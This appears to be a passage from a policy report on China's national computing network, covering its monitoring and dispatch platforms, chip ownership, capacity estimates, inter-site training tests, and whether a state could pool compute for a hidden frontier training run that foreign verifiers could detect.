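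The next obstacle was that different owners used different chips, software and ways of describing their machines. A 2025 action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, therefore called for common standards and identifiers by 2026. By then, the country's leading computing companies should also have connected their "public" capacity, which apparently means what they offer to outside customers. Most public computing nationwide should have standard connections by 2028.

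In April 2026, the Communist Party's Politburo named the computing network as one of six national networks to strengthen, alongside water and electricity. 人民日报's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), in the party newspaper People's Daily, quotes an official who expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network by 2030. 刘's *全国一体化算力网加快建设* (2026) reports on a June briefing where the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role in building it. NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao also acknowledged there that the technology and arrangements for monitoring and dispatching computing still needed breakthroughs.

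### What already works

Chinese announcements often describe plans, trials and finished services in similar language. The table separates them as they stood in late 2026.

| Part of the network | Status | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| National Supercomputing Internet | Working service | More than 30 centres and 800,000 users |
| Marketplace of the China Computing Platform | Working service | Over 200 sellers, 2,000 products and 10,000 registered business users |
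| National monitoring and dispatch platform | Pilot | 1.45 million PFLOPS monitored |
| Regional interconnection nodes | Approved | 17 nodes |
| Standard connections for most public computing | Plan for 2028 | Nationwide |
| Training one model across clusters with different chips | Plan | Clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips |

A PFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second. The official figures use 16-bit precision, at which one H100 is rated at almost exactly one PFLOPS.

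The two working services resemble online shops. The National Supercomputing Internet sells time on Chinese-made machines in nearly 70 configurations, along with more than 7,200 software products and other items, according to 环球网. Customers of the China Computing Platform can also use more than 300 AI models. People can buy computing through a shared portal, but these figures don't measure how often a platform moves a large job from one owner's machines to another's.

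The monitoring and dispatch platform belongs to a separate effort by the NDRC and the National Data Administration. More than 20 organisations that dispatch computing had joined it by late August, when 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) still called it a test and validation platform. Its monitoring system runs at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. Deng Qing of the laboratory called the system the network's "eyes" in the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026). The system collects data on the machines' locations, their workload and how fully they are used.

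In June, the platform covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, or about 72% of the country's AI computing. By August it covered more capacity but only about 66% of the latest national total, probably because data centres were opening faster than the platform could connect them.

The industry ministry is developing the China Computing Platform, which also has a monitoring system. The platform had linked ten provincial-level platforms by August 2025, and the ministry has since been connecting all 31. In September 2026 officials announced that it had achieved unified national monitoring, but 经济日报's *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (2026) doesn't give the share of machines covered. The same article lists an unclear inventory and slow monitoring among the problems the platform is meant to solve. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence than an inspector's count of the chips.

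Dispatching across provinces started from a low level. Chongqing's draft plan for 2025 to 2027, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, aimed to connect the city's dispatch platform to one provincial platform elsewhere in 2025 and to five by 2027. It also set a target of 30,000 PFLOPS of centrally dispatched AI computing for 2025. The final version, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), aims for 100,000 dispatchable PFLOPS by 2027, slightly less than the draft's 110,000.

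### Who owns the machines

The three state telecom operators, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run much of the long-distance network and own data centres. China Telecom has six clusters, each with roughly 10,000 Chinese-made accelerators, and 16 sites in the 100-megawatt class, according to IT之家's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026). China Mobile says it has several AI centres of similar size. Its Hubei branch manages its own 27 city data centres and idle machines that belong to other organisations.

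China Telecom also develops AI models. It trained Xing-4.1-Preview, a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The model uses 17 billion of those parameters for each token. The company is thus a provider, a developer and a carrier of other people's data, roles that mostly belong to different companies in the American cases described earlier.

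Local governments influence what gets built through planning, land and subsidies. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for vouchers that reduce customers' computing bills, according to 廉 (2026). Under the national plan for interconnection nodes, local companies and public institutions build and operate the regional nodes, while local officials supervise them.

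The largest publicly described machine in the network is Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, with 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. It is at the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet and connects to the national dispatch system. Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, designed it for both high-precision scientific calculations and AI, so any figure for the site's capacity depends partly on which kind of arithmetic is counted.

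Private companies own other very large sites. Alibaba has a data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, with about 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips, according to Globaia, which reproduces Epoch AI's data. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Both companies could offer part of their capacity on a national platform and keep the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that its total for China counts chips sold to Chinese companies and does not mean the government owns them.

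### How a job moves from buyer to machine

The official plan for the nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, explains how computing power should pass from seller to buyer. For example, a company in Shanghai might want 1,000 accelerators for ten days while a data centre in Gansu has that many idle.

The data centre first registers with the service centre of a regional node and receives an identifier for its machines. It must also file this identifier with the national node. The identifier encodes details such as the owner, location, type of computing and specification. The data centre then connects to the regional node through a standard interface, which lets the node's software detect the computing resources it offers.

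Next, the Shanghai company tells the service centre what it needs. The software searches for suitable machines and a network route to them, and a telecom operator can supply a dedicated line. A registered reseller distributes the job and makes sure it runs. The reseller may be a cloud company, a telecom operator or the organisation that runs the node.

The service centre handles the trade, but the 2025 action plan doesn't specify who bills customers, and it left the rules on measuring, pricing and trading computing for later. It proposed commercial trials in which customers pay by the "card-hour", meaning one accelerator for one hour. The Shanghai job would use 240,000 card-hours. A card-hour is a poor measure of work when the chips differ, since an H100's rated speed is nearly seven times an H20's. The two would need different prices, or a conversion like the one Epoch AI uses.

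Records of such a job would be in several places. The data centre's scheduler would log which machines ran it, the reseller would have the order, and the telecom operator could measure the traffic on a dedicated line. If the customer used a voucher, the local government would presumably have a record of that.

The node also collects information about the machines, the platform, the dispatching and the application, and sends it to the national node. Companies build the systems that serve the market, while the local communications administration, which regulates telecoms, builds those that assign identifiers and monitor operations. State regulators are therefore supposed to be able to see the trade without relying on the seller's invoices.

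The plan doesn't define how detailed that view must be. The national node might receive an entry for every job or only totals for each data centre, and a total would not identify one customer's training run. The procedure applies to computing offered for sale, and an owner that runs its own job on its own machines doesn't need a matching service.

### How much computing China has

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026. 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) confirms that the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. This is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s at their rated speed, less than half of what Epoch AI attributes to Google alone at the end of 2025. The Chinese total nearly tripled in a year, from the 788 EFLOPS reported in 环球网's *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速* (2025).

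| Machines | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All AI computing in China | June 2026 | 2,210,000 |
| Covered by the pilot monitoring platform | August 2026 | 1,470,000 |
| Inner Mongolia | May 2026 | 280,000 |
| Chongqing's target for dispatchable computing | 2027 | 101,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site | January 2026 | 32,000 |
| *For comparison:* Colossus 2, United States | November 2026 | about 1,160,000 |

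The Horinger and Colossus 2 figures are outside estimates from Epoch AI, while most of the others are converted from official numbers. The Zhangbei figure is the H20's rated speed multiplied by the reported number of chips. More than 200,000 H20s match only 32,000 H100s in rated speed, which makes Chinese announcements of "100,000-card" clusters hard to compare with American ones. The H20 is slow because Nvidia designed it to comply with American export limits.

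The national total covers only what officials call intelligent computing, which mostly means AI accelerators. Ordinary servers and traditional supercomputers are counted separately. AI computing makes up 96% of Hohhot's capacity of about 125,000 PFLOPS, but Hohhot has specialised in AI data centres and is unlikely to be typical of the country.

The September announcement doesn't divide the total between Nvidia and Chinese chips, so the mix is known only for particular sites. Sugon 8000 and China Telecom's six large clusters use Chinese chips, Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies counts Ascend chips and the weaker American chips made for the Chinese market, but not smuggled chips. Official statistics could include smuggled chips if their owners reported them, though an owner might prefer to describe them as something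 else.

At the end of March 2026, the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity. According to the research firm Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia alone had about 17%, or 277 EFLOPS, which the firm compares with the whole of Colossus 1 in Memphis. Projects already operating there account for only 7.46% of planned investment. Trivium China doubts that the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips. If it doesn't, the expansion depends on how many accelerators Chinese factories can produce.

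### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger gives outsiders an unusually good chance to check Chinese computing capacity without relying on official totals. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre it knew of. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment could support, company statements, and the availability and efficiency of Huawei's chips.

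Analysts use the images to work out when each building came into use, looking for finished roofs, cars outside and the coloured streaks that satellite cameras record over cooling towers when the fans are turning. On this evidence, the first AI building was operating by June 2025, with 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second raised the total to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third raised it to 81,000 by August. Epoch AI expects a fourth to bring the site to 104,000 by late December and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028.

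The Horinger site needs about 2.6 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same rated speed. Its computers can draw about 170 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Horinger therefore has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. An observer who judged a Chinese site by its electricity use, and assumed it had the latest Nvidia chips, would overestimate its computing capacity by a similar factor.

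The estimate is still uncertain because satellite images don't show how many chips are inside. For the building due to open in early 2028, Epoch AI relies on reports that it can support 100,000 accelerators and assumes that 76% of this capacity will be filled, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If Huawei fills a larger or smaller share of its buildings' capacity, the estimate will be wrong by the same proportion.

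### How much of it is idle

Reports about unused Chinese data centres often mix up three measures. Rack occupancy is the share of rack space that contains equipment. Time in use is the share of the day in which a machine has work. Utilisation, in the sense used for training runs, is the speed a chip achieves while working, as a share of its rated speed.

China's national rack occupancy was 71.4% at the end of June 2026, according to *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地* (李, 2026). That figure covers all kinds of computing, not only AI. The remaining 28.6% were empty racks rather than idle chips, so owners could install more machines quickly if they could get the chips and power.

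李 also reports that models in data centres achieve only 38% to 43% of the chips' rated speed, and describes the rest as idle. But that range is normal for large training jobs, and slightly better than the 35% assumed elsewhere for a frontier run. The provider can't give the unused capacity to someone else, because a chip that spends half its time waiting for data is still assigned to its job.

Evidence on how much of the time computing centres are in use comes mainly from organisations with an interest in good results. 新华社's *十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) quotes Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon, which helps run the Zhengzhou node, as saying that balancing work between centres had raised use across its network from below 50% to full load. A centre run by the industrial group Weiqiao and its partners reports nearly 100% use. Shandong province says that joining its network raised use at its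 computing centres by an average of 40%, but does not make clear whether that means percentage points.

These claims suggest that a lot of capacity went unused before the centres were connected and that operators want to fill it, but they don't show how many AI chips are free across the country at any hour. The monitoring platform should have better data, but no national figure appears to be public. Trivium China reports that Beijing has repeatedly warned local officials against building too many poor-quality data centres, which is further evidence that waste is a problem in some places.

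### Tests over long distances

Matching a customer with a distant data centre is much easier than getting several data centres to train one model, because the customer only has to send data and collect results.

By the end of 2025, China had built 145 trunk cables around the eight hubs, and a signal from any province could reach all eight within 20 milliseconds. That delay would matter little to two sites that exchange updates every ten seconds. Bandwidth matters more, and it can differ greatly between two routes with the same delay.

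In November 2026, China Telecom's research institute, the fibre maker YOFC and the equipment maker ZTE announced a test over 1,007 kilometres of hollow-core fibre. 东方财富网's *中国电信牵头完成全球首个千公里空芯光纤双向实时传输验证* (2026) puts the total capacity at 128 terabits a second, and 央视新闻's *千公里仅3.43毫秒！我国新一代通信网技术取得新突破* (2026), from state television, reports 64 in each direction. Light in this fibre travels through air instead of glass, so a signal crossed in 3.43 milliseconds, compared with about 5 in ordinary fibre.

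At that rate, the two sites in the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model could exchange the 800 GB needed at each step in 0.1 seconds. The link's capacity would make a difference to such a run, but the 1.6 milliseconds saved by the faster light would make almost none. The organisations that built the link also supplied the measurements. They tested only transmission, so their results don't show how efficiently chips at the two ends would train a model together.

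The Future Network Test Facility, a separate project, connects 40 cities and began operating in December 2025. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a company that works on data centres, says that the network spans about 2,000 kilometres and uses 55,000 kilometres of fibre. It also reports the project's claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre.

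That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the training method. Covenant-72B's chips were already computing about 94% of the time over the ordinary internet, using low-communication training. An independent test of the Chinese network would need to report the model, the number of chips at each site, the traffic between sites and how well the model learned.

Sugon has reported more specific measurements from inside a cluster of 100,000 chips. Its network moves a signal through three switches in less than a microsecond, 63% faster than a common Ethernet-based alternative, according to 李. The company says communication between chips stayed efficient as the network grew from thousands of chips to the whole cluster. These are the manufacturer's own results, but unlike the fibre test, they concern the kind of traffic that large expert models produce. A signal takes over 3,000 times longer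 to cross the experimental fibre than to cross Sugon's cluster.

The 2025 action plan includes software for training a single model, eventually with up to ten trillion parameters, across clusters with different makes of chip. That would let owners combine older Nvidia chips with Ascends and other Chinese accelerators. But in the clearest public example so far of large-scale training by a state operator, China Telecom trained Xing-4.1-Preview on 8,192 chips, all of one type.

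## Whether state compute could be pooled for a hidden run

A government could try to train a secret model by pooling chips from several owners and sites that are already in use for other work. It would have to gather enough suitable chips, connect them, move or disguise the existing users, keep the run going for months and keep the records secret. China is the obvious case to examine because its national computing network already connects and monitors machines from many owners. No strong public source reports that China or any other state has trained a model this way.

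### How many Chinese chips a run would need

Suppose the run takes 10^26 FLOP and has to finish in 120 days on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate this chip at about 0.76 of an H100, or roughly 7.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, assumes 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for a training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The number of chips is then:

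10^26 / (7.5 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 10,368,000 seconds) ≈ 43,000

This assumes that the chips never stop. Cunningham expects failures, restarts and communication delays to leave only 40% to 75% of the time for training, which raises the number of chips to between 57,000 and 107,000. The number also depends on the type of chip. Scaling up Cunningham's estimates for other runs gives about 85,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, which is no faster in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 142,000 of the older 910B.

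One site could supply enough 910Cs. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes what is probably China's largest AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated capacity of 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI believes its chips are all 910Cs, which would mean it has about 162,000 of them. Horinger has about 105,000 910Cs in operation. A run on 57,000 chips would use 35% of Ulanqab's chips or just over half of Horinger's.

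A run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP) would need 286,000 to 536,000 chips. Ulanqab and Horinger together have about 267,000. Huawei's site at Wuhu would bring the total to roughly 370,000 if it is about as large as Horinger. China would therefore have to pool sites for a run of that size, but not for one of 10^26 FLOP.

These comparisons assume that all the chips at a site can work as one machine, which may not be true. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* reports that Z.ai runs its new one-gigawatt site as several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. The best precedent for a larger machine is the training run for LongCat 2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says used more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10^25 FLOP and 33 days, and considers Meituan's account feasible, although outsiders can't verify it. A 10^26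 FLOP run on 57,000 910Cs would use slightly more chips than Meituan's, and probably faster ones, for nearly four times as long.

A state, unlike a company, can decide who receives the country's new chips. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so 57,000 chips is less than a month's supply. But a government can't simply order factories to make many more. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, is running its most advanced stable production process at over 93% of capacity, and that the fast memory these chips need is scarce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

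### Mixed chips and links between sites

China has at least ten makers of AI chips. Cunningham warns that their products can't simply be combined into one synchronised cluster, because they use different software, communication systems and number formats. This obstacle is smaller than the number of makers suggests, because most of the compute comes from Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese-made chips total about 904,000 H100-equivalents, of which Huawei's 910B and 910C account for 78%. But even the 910B comes in different versions. *ETH* (2026), a study of training on mixed hardware, used three that differ in speed, memory and communication.

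Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested training on mixed chips at a larger scale. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on up to 2,432 chips. Runs on 1,024 chips of four types reached between 77% and 104% of the combined speed of the four groups training separately. The higher figure required batches four times as large, and a frontier run can't keep enlarging its batches without wasting computation.

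The same experiments show that chips' rated speeds are a poor guide to how fast a mixed pool will train a model. One type of chip was rated at least one and a half times as fast as another but trained the model 31% more slowly, because of limited memory and communication bottlenecks. In a test with two types of chip, training took 26% longer when the software used a uniform schedule instead of one adapted to each type.

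Other evidence comes from much smaller tests. *HetCCL* (2026) reports that replacing two Nvidia servers with a mixed group of four raised training speed by 56%, although doubling the number of servers would ideally double the speed. Its largest group had eight servers.

The table shows how much these losses affect a run of 10^26 FLOP in 120 days. The mixed rows apply the 77% result to a pool with the same rated speed as the stated number of 910Cs.

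| Conditions | 910Cs or equivalent | Share of Ulanqab | Share of Ulanqab and Horinger combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lost time | 43,000 | 27% | 16% |
| Training 75% of the time | 57,000 | 35% | 21% |
| Training 75% of the time, mixed chips | 74,000 | 46% | 28% |
| Training 40% of the time | 107,000 | 66% | 40% |
| Training 40% of the time, mixed chips | 138,000 | 85% | 52% |

A government could avoid mixing chips within a cluster by using one type at each site and having the state carriers connect the sites. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) reports more than 70 transmission channels linking computing hubs and key regions. A private developer would have to buy such capacity and explain the need for it.

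The run could still be impractical if the link is too slow. In the earlier example of two sites training one model, sending 800 GB takes 6.4 seconds at one terabit a second, which fits within a ten-second step. At 100 Gb/s it takes 64 seconds, so a 120-day run would last more than two years. Adding chips wouldn't help, because the link would still limit the speed of each step. Low-communication training would avoid this problem, if it works for a run this large.

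Some of the relevant machines may end up close together anyway. Tom's Hardware describes a planned "data island" at Wuhu with large data centres for Huawei and all three state carriers. Its stated purpose is to provide faster inference for nearby cities such as Shanghai.

### Displacing users for four months

The 57,000 chips amount to about 2% of China's official AI computing total in June 2026. If the country reaches its target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, the same run would use about 0.4% of the total.

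Vacant data centres would be of little use without chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study of more than 1,000 facilities, finds high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. After launching its Kimi K3 model, the Chinese developer Moonshot suspended new subscriptions so that it could keep serving existing customers. To pool compute for a hidden run, a government would probably have to take chips from somebody who was using them.

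The state has more power than a company to remove paying customers, since it can invoke a national priority and override contracts, but someone would still lose the rental income. At the American rental prices used earlier, the chips would earn roughly $190 million to $375 million in 120 days, though Chinese prices may differ. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) reports high local debt and doubts about how much data centres benefit the local economy. Local officials who need the income have a reason to object, or at least to ask why the customers had to leave.

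A site with a plausible civilian purpose could make the change less conspicuous. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve its models, and currently has no plans to train on them. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about half of those chips. Nothing suggests that anyone intends to use them this way, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such a run from the declared use.

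The government would then have to keep the machines working. It could give the run priority for spare parts and repair crews, but that wouldn't prevent hardware failures. Huawei says it has reduced daily training failures by 70%, but Cunningham notes that the company gave no starting point, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

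Cunningham thinks that work other than the final training run may take four-fifths or more of a secret programme's computing. This work could use a mix of chip types, because small experiments, evaluations and fine-tuning can run as separate jobs. A national pool would therefore be more useful for the research behind a model than for its final training run.

### Keeping the records closed

The run would leave records with data centres, carriers and monitoring platforms. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that the national computing service platform alone has accumulated billions of monitoring records. A government can classify these records, forbid staff to discuss them and stop the domestic press from reporting a leak. State carriers own about a third of national data-centre capacity, so many of the people involved already work for the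 state.

Investors might not learn much either. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity but is privately held, and Everlyn and colleagues note that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. But VNET, which owns the Ulanqab campus, is listed in the United States and has said publicly that the campus handles training-related work.

Even so, information about Chinese AI computing does leak. In July 2026 a transcript circulated online in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in a private discussion that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. The reports about DeepSeek's planned site and Z.ai's clusters also came from unnamed sources. Those were commercial secrets, and people would probably be more careful with information if leaking it could send them to prison.

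Every additional site brings in more people who might talk. For example, if each site had an independent 10% chance of a leak, a run spread across five sites would have a 41% chance of at least one leak.

Purchases also leave public records. Global Times' *Can China’s chips power its AI boom?* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, describes a China Telecom tender for an estimated 5,248 AI servers. If each server holds eight chips, that is about 42,000 chips, close to the minimum for the run. The newspaper, which was disputing claims about smuggled American chips, argues that such notices make China's build-out "far from opaque". That is reasonable for purchases, but a tender can't show what the machines will do after delivery.

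### Pooling compared with one dedicated site

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, using a dedicated site looks easier than pooling compute. The government would deal with one owner, one type of chip and one group of staff, and the run wouldn't depend on long-distance links. The government could also describe the whole site as a customer-service project from the start, so it would have no customers to remove.

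The best argument for pooling is that no single site would have to give up much of its capacity. Ten sites could each contribute 5,700 chips, and each site's operator might explain the loss as maintenance or a large local order. This would matter most if foreign observers were watching the biggest sites closely, or if clearing one of them would interrupt a well-known service. But with ten sites, more owners and staff have to give the same explanation, and more records have to match it. Pooling is more attractive for runs several times larger, which no single Chinese site could finish in 120 days. For smaller runs, the national network adds less to China's ability to hide training than its size might suggest.

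### What foreign observers can see

Foreign analysts have studied Chinese computing through satellite images, official statistics, company filings, tenders, chip sales and customs records. Most of this evidence concerns whether machines exist. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a study that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. That gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show where the servers went.

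Some documents show only what companies intend to do. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg found plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in tenders and filings. The documents did not show how the companies would obtain the chips.

Satellite images can reveal a little about how a data centre is being used. The moving fans and water vapour at Horinger indicate that its machines are giving off heat, but both training and inference produce heat. A busy site isn't suspicious in itself, since Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity.

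The estimates are also too uncertain to reveal missing chips. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a range more than twice as wide as the 43,000 the hidden run would use. ChinaTalk's interval for all the computing available to China is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, a range about 70 times as wide as the hidden run's use. Its central estimate of 2.8 million includes about a million H100-equivalents rented abroad, and foreign providers would hold the records of a secret run on those chips.

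According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts sometimes don't know who uses a data centre or how much of it each user takes up. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab but marks both entries as speculative.

An agreement could fill some of these gaps. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that states could agree to make identified data centres produce logs of their use. How much access would be enough is partly a political question. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three nuclear inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that the numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept.

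*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes checking whether two states are keeping an arms agreement from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for civilian nuclear material diverted to weapons. A hidden run inside a civilian computing network would resemble that kind of diversion, but no agency has comparable access to China's chips. Panda also warns against planning for the worst case whenever information is missing, which applies here because a state's ability to hide a run is not evidence that it has done so.

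### The United States and the Gulf

The United States has far larger sites, but its government owns few of the machines. Epoch AI's current list puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, a 120-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 28,000 H100s, or 2% of that site, so the government would not need to pool several sites. It would need the owner's cooperation, though. Companies own the five largest American sites on the list, and most of those companies report to public shareholders and can challenge government orders in court.

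Gulf governments control national companies and the press more closely, which makes them more like China. Their public announcements are an unreliable guide to their capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with activity on the ground at a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and at xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. But Gulf states buy their most advanced chips from American companies, and Washington can demand information about how the chips are used as a condition of the export licence. It can't set that condition on chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.
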